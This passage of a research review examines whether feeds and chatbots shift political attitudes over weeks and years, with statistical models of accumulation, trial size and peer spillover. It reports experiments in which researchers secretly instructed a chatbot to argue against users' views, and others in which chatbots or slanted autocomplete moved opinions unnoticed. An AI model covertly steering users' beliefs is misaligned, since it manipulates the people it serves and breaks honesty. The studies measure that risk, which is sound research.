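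The choice of posts matters too. X's ordinary algorithm changes many things at once, adding more entertainment as well as more posts from activists. Piccardi and colleagues changed only the posts they thought most likely to make people hostile. That could explain why affective polarisation changed in their one-week trial but not during seven weeks with X's own algorithm.

### Twenty-three minutes on an imitation of YouTube

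In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether one-sided recommendations make people's views more extreme, using a website they built to look and work like YouTube. They ran four experiments, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage, with just under 9,000 Americans.

In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about the policy and, a week later, watched a first video on it. They chose each following video from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. For a random half of participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the previous video, while the other half got two from each side. Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site and then answered the policy questions again.

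The slanted recommendations influenced what people watched but rarely changed their opinions. Only two effects on policy views remained significant after correction for the number of tests, both in one of the minimum-wage experiments. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 further to the right and moved moderates whose first video was conservative by 0.05.

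The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory that recommendations become steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or grew more extreme. The increasingly extreme sequence had no detectable additional effect on their views.

This is good evidence against the claim that a short session of one-sided recommendations radicalises most viewers. The surveys could detect persuasion, since in some of the experiments moderates whose first video was conservative ended up with more conservative views than those whose first video was liberal.

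But people chose only slightly different videos when recommendations were slanted rather than balanced. Slanted recommendations raised the share of chosen videos that matched people's own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Over four choices, that is about a quarter of a video for liberals and about half a video for conservatives. On X, by contrast, participants used a different feed for seven weeks.

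The YouTube experiments could also have missed an effect as large as the one on X. The smallest changes the first three could usually detect were 0.02 to 0.04 on the policy scale. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.25, which is plausible for such a scale, those changes would be 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations, a range that includes the 0.12 found on X.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out effects that take months or years, or effects on a small, susceptible group. Their website did not tailor its recommendations to a person's viewing history. Each participant used it for only one session, so their choices could not affect what they saw the following week. On X, by contrast, following an activist could bring that person's posts into a user's feed for years.

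## Do chatbots change their users' views over weeks of ordinary use?

Participants spent 23 minutes on the imitation YouTube site, but someone may use the same chatbot every day for years. To test whether a chatbot can change opinions gradually, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built one and secretly told it to argue against its users' views. They report in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that users' opinions hardly changed.

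### A chatbot with a hidden opinion

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 signed up. The chatbot ran on two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and worked much like ChatGPT. New users could import their preferences from an assistant they already used. They then spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, partly by doing paid tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim.

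In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For one group of 1,422, they instructed the chatbot to argue against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone with no conditions attached. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions, but one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end of the study.

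The chatbot's hidden instructions let it bring up basic income only when a conversation was already about something related, such as jobs or taxes, and then only briefly and at most once per conversation. Participants knew that the study might expose them to persuasive information. They earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

Velez and his colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions on it to be easy to change. Many Americans don't have firm views on it, and it fits into everyday conversations about work and money. Even so, the chatbot seldom had occasion to bring it up, and after five weeks had mentioned it to only a third of the treatment group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60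 percent of the treatment group, in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

### Eight weeks against one conversation

The final survey measured support for basic income in general, for a payment of 1,500 dollars a month, and for guaranteeing everyone enough to live on. The hidden arguments moved people's answers by 0.034 SD towards the chatbot's side, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.069 SD. The researchers count this as statistically significant because they had planned to test only for movement towards the chatbot's side, which requires weaker evidence than testing for movement in either direction.

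The single open conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much as the hidden arguments did. In a vote on the $1,500 payment, the hidden arguments would have shifted the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

Part of the gap arises because many people never encountered the hidden arguments. The instructions raised the share of people who had heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. The estimated effect on those people is therefore 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 SD, still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The hidden arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

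More exposure didn't make the hidden arguments more effective. Before the treatment, some people's conversations had offered many openings to bring up basic income, while others' had offered very few. The third with the most openings later had an average of 1.9 persuasive conversations each, compared with 0.8 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. However, the comparison covers only a narrow range of one or two brief arguments, so it provides little evidence about the effect of fifty.

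Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the hidden arguments were weeks old by the final survey. The hidden instructions had an effect of 0.10 SD among people who had a conversation with an opening to bring up basic income in the 24 hours before that survey, and 0.06 SD among those who had one in the seven days before it. This would fit an influence that fades within days, but Velez and colleagues warn against a causal reading, because people's choice of topics determined who was in these groups.

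The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the first effect was so small. So we don't know how much of either effect lasted.

The researchers also asked one question about basic income every week to see whether the effect would build up. None of the seven weekly estimates differed clearly from zero, and they showed no upward trend. This is only weak evidence against a gradual build-up, because few people had encountered the argument in the early weeks. If a third of the group had moved by 0.07 SD, the average would have moved by about 0.02 SD, roughly the standard error in each weekly survey.

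### Drift that every group shares

The experiment tested one position that the researchers had planted. It doesn't show what happens when a chatbot leans slightly in the same direction on hundreds of subjects, whether by design or by accident. Velez and colleagues point out that outside audits could detect a broad slant more easily than a slant on one policy. But even when a slant is easy to find in a chatbot's answers, its effect on users may be hard to measure.

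All three groups used an AI assistant throughout, so the experiment can't detect a change that AI use caused equally in all of them. If twelve weeks with any chatbot made people more worried about losing their jobs to AI, and so raised their support for basic income by 0.2 SD, support would rise by the same amount in every group and the researchers would still estimate an effect of 0.034 SD. Across the three groups, average trust in the chatbot did rise during the first four weeks, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Without a group that used no AI, we can't tell whether using the chatbot caused this.

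Velez and colleagues also pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions, whereas a company with an agenda would probably push everyone the same way, including people who already agreed with it. The direction may matter, since the hidden arguments moved opponents towards basic income by 0.057 SD but supporters away from it by only 0.022 SD, perhaps because arguments against it were harder to work into a conversation. The researchers had not planned this comparison.

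A company could have its chatbot argue more forcefully, but users might notice. Even with the restrained instructions, the treatment group was 0.13 SD more inclined than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it to a friend. Their suspicion of the chatbot therefore increased more than their agreement with it. However, the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on biased sources.

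### How long does a conversation's effect last?

In a pilot on the same platform, the chatbot's effect on users' views faded after the pilot ended. For about a week in July 2026, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to a random half that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. On an index of five questions, the one-sided version moved people 0.17 SD towards its position during the pilot. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10 SD, and for the next several weeks it stayed between 0.06 and 0.08. About nine weeks after the pilot ended it was 0.03 SD, with an interval from roughly −0.06 to +0.11, so there may have been no effect left.

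Answers to factual questions changed most. People who heard the one-sided case became less likely to agree that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health, or that scientists consider it harmful. The question closest to a preference was whether the government should ban under-16s from social media, and support for a ban did not clearly change in any survey. The pilot therefore gives better evidence of a temporary change in beliefs than of a change in what people wanted.

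*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports effects that did not fade. In the study, 53 people at the University of Hong Kong rated eight situations, such as a manager promoting a relative who is bad at her job, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After rating each situation, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations the chatbot tried to change their judgement of the situation, and in the other four it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the situation again, and 47 of them rated it a third time 14 to 16 days later.

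The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The table gives the average ratings.

| | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The abstract describes the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, so the evidence shows only that the effects persisted.

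Regression to the mean may have distorted these results, as it may have in the study of Reddit, because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. The stable average after neutral conversations doesn't rule this out, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones would cancel out. If ratings normally lost a fifth of their distance from an average of 5.58 over two weeks, the high ratings would fall by 0.38 points and the low ones would rise by 0.48 without any persuasion. That would account for more than half of the shift towards leniency and a third of the shift towards strictness. Regression could also look like a lasting effect, since people who no longer remember their first answer have no reason to return to it.

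Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean as an explanation. A larger trial could avoid the problem by choosing the chatbot's direction at random, regardless of the first rating.

"Moral values" is also a broad description of what changed. Participants discussed a particular situation with the chatbot and then judged it again. Someone may become more forgiving of one manager without caring less about fairness. Participants' views on how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved changed less consistently, and the overall effect on those views had disappeared after two weeks.

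### When the chatbot remembers its user

A chatbot that knows its user might become more influential over time. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested some of the steps by which this could happen. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot remembered the previous conversations, another's had a profile of the user based on a long questionnaire, and the control group's knew nothing about its user.

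With each session, people felt closer to the chatbot and found it more competent and useful. This happened at about the same rate in all three groups, so personalisation did not seem to be the reason. But the memory group began to reveal personal details faster than the control group. Both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice after the first session, even though the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the personalised chatbots' different instructions may explain this.

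Some of the changes were in people's views on how AI should be used, which are closer to preferences than ratings of the chatbot are. After five days, participants agreed more that it is acceptable to share intimate information with an AI system (up 0.74 points on average) and to seek friendship from a chatbot (up 0.47 points). On these and two similar questions, no personalised group differed from the control group by more than 0.22 points. People in the control and memory groups also became less comfortable asking friends and experts for advice, while those in the questionnaire group did not.

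A comparison between the three groups would therefore miss most of the change, which is the kind of shared drift that the basic income experiment couldn't detect. But the trial can't show that AI caused the change because, unlike the trial that paid people to give up ChatGPT, it had no group without AI. Answering the same questions every day, or being paid to confide in a chatbot, might have made the practice seem more normal. Akbulut and colleagues also took their last measurements straight after the fifth session, so it's unclear whether the new attitudes lasted.

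### Suggestions while people write

AI can also influence people by suggesting what to write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant that favoured one side and offered to continue the text whenever they paused. The task took about six minutes.

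In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of people who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 SD and the critical one by 0.19 SD in the other direction, so the mere presence of an assistant can't explain the effects. Most people seem not to have noticed the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30 percent said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable.

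*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by some of the same researchers, with 2,582 participants. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up almost half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone. Reading a list of the same arguments before writing had a smaller effect, so new information can't be the whole explanation. People may partly infer their opinions from what they write. However, opinions also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggestions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

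In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before the writing task, which covered subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, and warning people about its bias did not help. But Dolan notes that the experiments measured only short-term effects. The early survey recorded only people's starting opinions, so it can't show how long they kept their new ones.

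### Who brings up the subject?

These experiments differ more in how the subject came up and how long the researchers kept measuring than in how large an effect AI can have.

| Experiment | Contact with the AI | Who raised the subject | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, hidden arguments | Eight weeks, with about two mentions of basic income per person | The chatbot, when it found an opening | End of the eight weeks |
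| Velez and colleagues, open argument | One conversation | The researchers | Straight afterwards |
| Velez and colleagues, social media pilot | About a week of paid discussion | The researchers | Nine weeks later |
| Teng and colleagues | Four persuasive conversations of five minutes | The researchers | Two weeks later |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five conversations of 15 to 20 minutes | The researchers | Straight after the fifth |
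| Jakesch and colleagues | One short text | The researchers | Straight afterwards |

Only the first row tests how often persuasive moments arise when people choose what to talk about, while the others show what can happen once one has arisen. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that AI's ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real-world influence, and a simple calculation supports this. If 5 percent of a chatbot's users have one openly persuasive conversation about a policy, and each of them moves by 0.36 SD, the average across all users moves by 0.05 × 0.36 = 0.018 SD. That is about half the effect of the hidden arguments, and some of it will probably fade.

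How rare political conversations are depends on what counts as political. On the experimental platform, only 0.7 percent of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the 2026 midterm elections, 0.3 percent concerned immigration and 0.04 percent abortion. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September. Elections and voting came up in about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01 percent. But politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for 5.75 percent. Chatbots therefore have about ten times as many chances to influence what people want from schools or housing policy as they have to discuss elections.

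Someone using a writing assistant to draft a letter to a newspaper about fracking has already chosen the subject, so the assistant could influence their views just by suggesting how to finish their sentences. People who used Change.org's AI tool to write petitions had also chosen their subjects. In the experiments on writing assistants, however, researchers assigned the subject, so the results don't show how often people use AI to write about politics, or whether those who do hold opinions too firm for suggestions to change.

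## Why can a study lasting weeks miss a change that takes years?

Most trials of feeds and chatbots last between a single session and three months, but people use the real systems for years. A short trial can measure the effect of a few weeks of exposure, but to estimate the effect of ten years, researchers also need to know how much of each month's influence lasts into the next.

### How small pushes add up

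Suppose a chatbot raises its users' support for rent control by 0.02 SD every month, and half of any influence survives from one month to the next. After one month the effect is 0.02 SD. After two it is 0.03 SD, made up of 0.02 from the second month and 0.01 left over from the first. In general, if the monthly push is b and a share r survives each month, the effect after n months is:

b × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

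If nothing fades, r is 1 and the effect is n × b. If r is below 1, the effect rises towards a ceiling of b ÷ (1 − r), at which the amount that fades each month equals the amount added.

The table shows what a push of 0.02 SD a month adds up to.

| Share surviving each month (r) | Effect after two months | Effect after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 SD | 2.4 SD |
| 0.9 | 0.038 SD | 0.2 SD |
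| 0.5 | 0.030 SD | 0.04 SD |

After two months the three effects are almost the same, but after ten years the largest is 60 times the smallest. A single measurement at two months also can't show both how large each monthly push is and how quickly its effect fades. An effect of 0.038 SD could come from monthly pushes of 0.02 SD that keep 90 percent of their effect from one month to the next, or from monthly pushes of 0.025 SD that keep half. The first would eventually add up to 0.2 SD and the second to only 0.05 SD.

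Simply multiplying a two-month result by 60 gives an implausibly large shift of 2.4 SD. That would turn an even split into about 99 to 1, whereas the unusually fast rise in American acceptance of same-sex relationships between 1973 and 2018 was a shift of about 1.4 SD, if opinions follow a bell curve. Even if influence never fades, the effect added each month will probably shrink, because the most easily persuaded people change their minds first and strong supporters of rent control have little further to go.

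### How many people would a trial need?

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect at the 5 percent significance level. The effect then has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, which gives a simple formula for a trial with two equal groups:

people per group = 2 × (2.8 ÷ effect in SD)²

To detect an effect of 0.01 SD, a trial needs about 157,000 people in each group. Asking everyone the same question before the trial reduces that number, because much of the variation in their final answers already existed then. If the first and last answers are correlated at 0.8, the first explain 0.8² = 64 percent of the variation in the last, so the trial needs only 36 percent as many people, or about 56,000 per group.

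That is still about 112,000 people in total, more than five times as many as in the 2020 trial that paid people to quit Facebook.

Telling the first two rows of the table apart after two months would be harder still, because their effects differ by only 0.002 SD. Even if researchers knew the size of the monthly push, they would need about 3.9 million people per group, or 1.4 million with the baseline question.

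### Could a small estimate hide a large total?

In the Facebook trial, five extra weeks away from the platform lowered affective polarisation by an estimated 0.031 standard deviations (SD), with a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to 0.062. At the national growth rate of 0.021 SD a year, polarisation takes about 18 months to rise by the estimated amount.

The estimate is too large to be believable as a rate, though. An effect of 0.031 SD every five weeks would add up to 3.2 SD in ten years, but actual growth was about 0.2 SD. Either most of such an effect fades or the true effect is much smaller. Allcott and colleagues conclude that any contribution from Facebook is either small or builds up over more than five weeks.

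Tom Cunningham, a former Facebook and Twitter economist, argues in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* that the 2020 feed experiments are also compatible with a large total effect of social media on polarisation. In those experiments, changing the feed shifted affective polarisation by less than 0.03 SD. By his figures, polarisation had grown by 1.1 SD over 40 years.

Cunningham then lists reasons the experiments capture only part of social media's influence. They reduced people's exposure to political content on Facebook by only about 15 percent. They were short, and they changed one person's feed but not those of her friends and family. They also took place after Facebook had already sharply reduced the amount of partisan content. Adjusting roughly for these differences, he thinks the total effect is likely to be 10 or 20 times what such experiments would measure.

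These differences could easily multiply to a factor of 10 to 20. If effects are proportional to exposure, removing all political content would have 1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.7 times the effect of removing 15 percent of it. Everything else, including time, then has to contribute only a factor of 1.5 to 3. That is modest, since going from six weeks to ten years would multiply the effect by more than 80 if none of it faded.

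Multiplying 0.03 SD by 10 or 20 gives 0.3 to 0.6 SD. If polarisation grew evenly over the 40 years, it rose by about 0.4 SD between 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, and 2020. A total effect in Cunningham's range could therefore explain all of the growth since 2006. But 0.03 SD is an upper limit, so the true effect in the experiments, and therefore the multiplied total, could also be zero.

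Cunningham himself doubts that social media explains most of the growth. Polarisation had been rising for 20 years before social media existed, and much of the rise since 2014 was among people without internet access. Cable television and talk radio also carry a lot of partisan material, and other countries haven't seen a similar increase.

In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) makes a related argument about teenagers' mental health. To learn how two years of social media use affects a 16-year-old, researchers would ideally compare her with one who has never used it. Most trials instead compare someone who has used it for two years and three weeks with someone who used it for two years and then stopped for three weeks.

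In the accumulation model, suppose each month of using a platform moves a person by 0.02 SD and nothing fades. Someone who has used it for 25 months has moved by 0.50 SD, while someone who used it for 24 months and then quit for one has moved by 0.48 SD. A trial comparing them would correctly find a difference of 0.02 SD, but the total effect of the 25 months is 25 times as large.

In this model, quitting for a month has the same effect as joining for a month, in the opposite direction. But Felton suggests that a teenager may learn from social media to compare herself constantly with other people, and that a few weeks away may do little to break the habit, while a newcomer might pick it up within weeks. The experiment on X's feed found a similar asymmetry. Felton also accepts that the benefits of quitting might wear off as people get used to being away, in which case a longer trial would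 find a smaller effect.

### How much of a chatbot's influence survives?

The main reply to these arguments is that persuasion fades. Researchers can measure how fast by questioning people again after the persuasion has stopped. In one of the experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them to take one side. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. If 40 percent of the effect remains after each month (r = 0.4), a push of 0.02 SD a month can never add up to more than about 0.033 SD.

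In a longer follow-up, however, most of AI's effect on attitudes faded. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with AI initially moved people's attitudes by 12.9 percentage points. When researchers contacted the same people again 5 to 10 months later, usually after about 10, the effect was 1.9 points (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. In a separate test with donations to Save the Children, neither AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

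About 15 percent of the AI's effect on attitudes remained. If 60 percent had faded every month, almost nothing would have been left after ten months. The two results come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that part of the influence fades quickly and part lasts much longer.

The part of each push that lasts could add up to a large change over years. Suppose 15 percent of each push stays for good and the rest vanishes within a month. A push of 0.02 SD a month would then leave 0.003 SD behind each time, or 0.36 SD after ten years, more than ten times the ceiling of 0.033 SD. Given the confidence interval, the lasting share could be anywhere from 3 to 26 percent, which would put the ten-year total between 0.07 and 0.6 SD. These totals assume that the hundredth conversation about rent control is as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely, and that any effect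 still present after ten months will last ten years.

In Teng and colleagues' small study of moral judgements, the effect seemed to grow rather than fade. Their overall index of persuasion rose from 0.087 straight after the conversations to 0.158 two weeks later. But it also rose after the neutral conversations, from −0.020 to 0.030, so the gap between the two grew only slightly.

There is also little direct evidence that influence builds up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the hidden arguments had moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations by the end. Allcott and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarisation in their December survey, about a month after people could return to Facebook. This is consistent with the effect fading, although the effect in November was not clearly different from zero either.

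### When is a drift too slow to study?

Short experiments may find so little because some attitudes change slowly. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the chronological feed experiment, says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that such attitudes are "very slow to change". Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that temporarily changing one source of information often has no measurable effect while all the others stay the same. It describes an internal Facebook study, larger than the 2020 experiments, in which big changes to the algorithm had no effect on users' well-being. That study recommended asking people about specific experiences with content instead of their general feelings.

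But if supporters of the theory explain every null result by saying the real effect is slower, no evidence could count against it. The theory is testable only if they say how large the effect is each month and how much of it lasts.

Suppose someone claims that a feed moves people by 0.01 SD a month and that the changes don't fade. A one-month trial would need 157,000 people per group to test this. After a year the predicted effect is 0.12 SD, and a trial would need only about 1,100 people per group, because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If that trial found no effect, that would be strong evidence against the claim. Running a trial for longer can therefore be a much cheaper way to detect slow drift than recruiting more people.

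A drift can also be too slow to matter. A push of 0.0001 SD a month that never fades adds up to 0.012 SD in ten years, enough to shift an evenly divided vote by about half a percentage point. Few studies could detect that, but it would change very little in those ten years. The exception is influence that spreads between people, which even a long trial can miss if the trial changes only some people's feeds.

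### Experiments that lasted for years

Technology companies have run much longer experiments than academics have, mostly to find out how many ads their users will tolerate. Pandora, an American internet radio service, gave almost 35 million listeners different numbers of ads from June 2014 to April 2016. Each listener stayed in the same randomly chosen group for all 21 months. Nine groups heard three, four or six ad breaks an hour, with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break.

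*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that one extra ad an hour reduced listening time by about 2.1 percent in the study's final month. The effect grew for 12 to 15 months before it levelled off. A trial of a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

If an effect levels off at three times its two-month size, the accumulation model implies an r of about 0.8. The effect would then reach about 90 percent of its ceiling after a year, roughly as the effect on Pandora did. If a feed's influence on political preferences built up at the same pace, its long-run effect would be three times the two-month result, not 60 times.

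But preferences may not change at the same speed as listening habits. Even on Pandora, the speed depended on what was measured. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second experiment that changed the number of ads for more than seven million users over 18 months. Listening time took more than a year to settle, while subscriptions to the ad-free service took less than six months.

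Goli and colleagues also checked what they would have concluded without random assignment. They compared listeners who happened to hear more or fewer ads, using panel and other methods. These comparisons exaggerated the effect on listening and suggested that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, when in the experiment more ads increased them. So following people for a long time doesn't make up for a poor comparison group.

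Pandora's listeners may have found the service more annoying without wanting music any less. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains a method Google developed to separate such an immediate reaction from a lasting change in the user. Two groups see different ads for several months, and then both see the same ads. Any difference in how they behave during this "post-period" must come from the ads they saw earlier. Google used this method to study whether people learn to ignore search ads.

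The first comparison gives results only at the end of the experiment, so Google added a second that gives them every day. One group sees the new ads throughout. Each day, Google also draws a new group from users who normally see the old ads and shows them the new ones for that day only. Both groups see the same ads that day, so a difference in their clicks shows how the long exposure has changed people so far.

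Hohnhold and colleagues tracked ten changes to Google's ads this way. Users' willingness to click changed quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached a new level, as the accumulation model predicts when r is below 1. The effects were large enough that Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

The same design would work for political preferences. Researchers could give two groups different feeds for a year, then give both the same feed for a month before the final survey. Any difference that remained could not be a reaction to what people had read that week. Surveying them again later would show how quickly the difference faded. But, as on X, people might follow new accounts during the year, so their feeds would still differ even with the same algorithm.

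Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned about 0.5 percent of new users to a group that sees no ads in the news feed for as long as they use Facebook. Companies call this a holdout group because they hold a feature back from it to measure the feature's long-term effect. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used the group to test whether years of ads make Facebook less valuable to people.

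In spring 2022, the researchers offered 53,083 Facebook users in 13 countries between 5 and 100 dollars to give up the site for a month, and a random few of those who accepted received a real offer. The median price for giving it up was $31.95 among users without ads and $31.04 among users with them. This difference was not significant, but the study could usually detect only differences of at least $3.18. The researchers also found no difference among the users who had been in the experiment longest, so there was no sign of an effect that grew over the years.

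An earlier version of the study, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), reports that users with ads had spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook in the previous week than users without ads. The paper suggests that ads may draw people to other sites. Time spent and stated value gave different results, so even a long experiment can miss a change if it measures the wrong outcome.

A holdout group like this would be very useful for studying preference drift. The 2022 survey reached 13,449 people without ads and 39,717 with them. A survey of that size could usually detect a difference of about 0.03 SD in, for example, how much people want expensive clothes. Over five years in the experiment, a push of only 0.0005 SD a month would add up to that difference if none of the effect faded. No eight-week trial could detect a push nearly that small.

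But researchers can use the group to study only the effects of ads, and they need Meta's help to survey it. Five of the study's seven authors were Meta employees at the time. To test the recommender itself, a company would have to give some new users a chronological feed from the day they joined and keep them on it for years. The results would still not show what would happen if everyone had such a feed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation about removing ads.

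### Predicting the long-term effect from early signs

Researchers can sometimes estimate a long-term effect without waiting for it. Doctors often judge a cancer treatment by whether the tumour shrinks, because survival takes years to measure. Tumour size is a surrogate, a short-term outcome that stands in for a later one. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into a single prediction of the later outcome.

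The method combines a short experiment, which measures how a treatment changes the surrogates, with data that follow other people for years and show how the surrogates predict the long-term outcome. Suppose a two-month experiment finds that an algorithm leads people to follow two more political activists, and that in an older panel, each activist a person followed predicted 0.03 SD more support for rent control five years later. The estimated long-term effect is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 SD.

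Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme in California that researchers had followed for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used the other three sites to learn how early outcomes relate to later ones. They then predicted Riverside's long-term results from its first six quarters of data. The predictions came close to the real nine-year effect on employment, and their standard errors were 35 percent smaller.

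The method assumes that the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogates. The rent control estimate would be too low if the algorithm also increased support through posts from accounts people never followed. It would be too high if the people in the panel who followed activists were already becoming more supportive of rent control for other reasons. Researchers can't test this assumption when one dataset lacks the long-term outcome and the other doesn't record who had the treatment. The method also assumes that the surrogates predict the long-term outcome equally well in both datasets, which is doubtful if the panel dates from before chatbots.

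Feeds and chatbots pose another problem because people keep using them. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) points out that earlier surrogate methods estimate the long-term effects of short treatments. Applied to a two-month trial of a feed, they would predict how those two months affect someone's views ten years later, not how ten years of use would affect them. If the feed shifted views by 0.02 SD a month and the shifts never faded, two months of use would shift them by 0.04 SD and ten years by 2.4 SD. The paper proposes a method for treatments that continue.

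Google used its own long experiments to predict the effects of continued exposure. *Focus on the Long-Term* describes a model that uses short-term measures, such as ad relevance, to predict how users' willingness to click will change. Each experiment usually took about three months and gave only one data point, so even Google had very little data for building the model.

Athey and colleagues recommend that researchers build a library of surrogates that have correctly predicted long-term results in several studies. For job training, researchers can draw on programmes they have followed for years. For preference drift, they would need trials in which they randomly assign people to different feeds or chatbots and record what those people want several years later, and such trials are very rare.

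## What do experiments miss when people influence one another?

When researchers randomise individuals, the difference between the two groups measures the technology's effect only if no person's answers depend on anyone else's exposure. Researchers call this the no-interference assumption. If a feed makes a tenant keener on rent control and she persuades her neighbour, the assumption is false, and the consequences depend on whether the neighbour is in the trial.

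Suppose researchers randomly assign half the residents of a small town to a feed with many posts about evictions, and support for rent control rises by 0.03 SD in that half. Those residents share some of the posts with friends in the control group, which raises average support in that group by 0.01 SD. The trial then finds an effect of only 0.02 SD, because the control group no longer shows what the town would have been like without the feed.

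Contamination can also exaggerate an effect. Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Network experimentation at scale*, give the example of a food delivery app that tests a feature meant to make people order faster. The extra orders leave fewer drivers for the control group, so the feature looks more effective than it is.

A trial with 2,000 people scattered across a large country mostly avoids contamination, since few of them know one another. Its estimate may be right for one person who changes her feed while everyone around her keeps theirs, but wrong for a society in which everyone's feed changes. Felton compares this to quitting smoking in a badly ventilated apartment building. A resident who quits alone still breathes her neighbours' smoke, so a trial that asks one person per building to quit would find a smaller effect on lung cancer than a trial that asks whole buildings to quit. For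 questions about society, researchers want the average effect of exposing everyone versus exposing no one, which Imbens (2024) defines in *Interference and Complex Experiments*.

### How a small effect can multiply

A simple model shows how far apart the two answers can be. Suppose a person's view depends on her own exposure and on what other people think:

change in her view = β × her own exposure + γ × average change in other people's views

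Exposure is 1 if she uses the feed and 0 if she doesn't. β is the feed's direct effect, and γ is how far she moves when the average view of others moves by one unit. In a small trial, the average view in society stays the same, so the difference between the groups is β. If everyone uses the feed, everyone's view changes by the same amount, Y. Then Y = β + γY, which gives:

Y = β ÷ (1 − γ)

If β = 0.03 SD and γ = 0.5, the feed first moves everyone by 0.03 SD. People then respond to one another's new views and move by another 0.015 SD, then 0.0075 SD, and so on. The total shift approaches 0.06 SD. If γ = 0.9, the total is 0.30 SD, ten times the small trial's estimate. In an evenly split vote, a shift of 0.03 SD would change one side's vote share by about one percentage point, and a shift of 0.30 SD would change it by about twelve.

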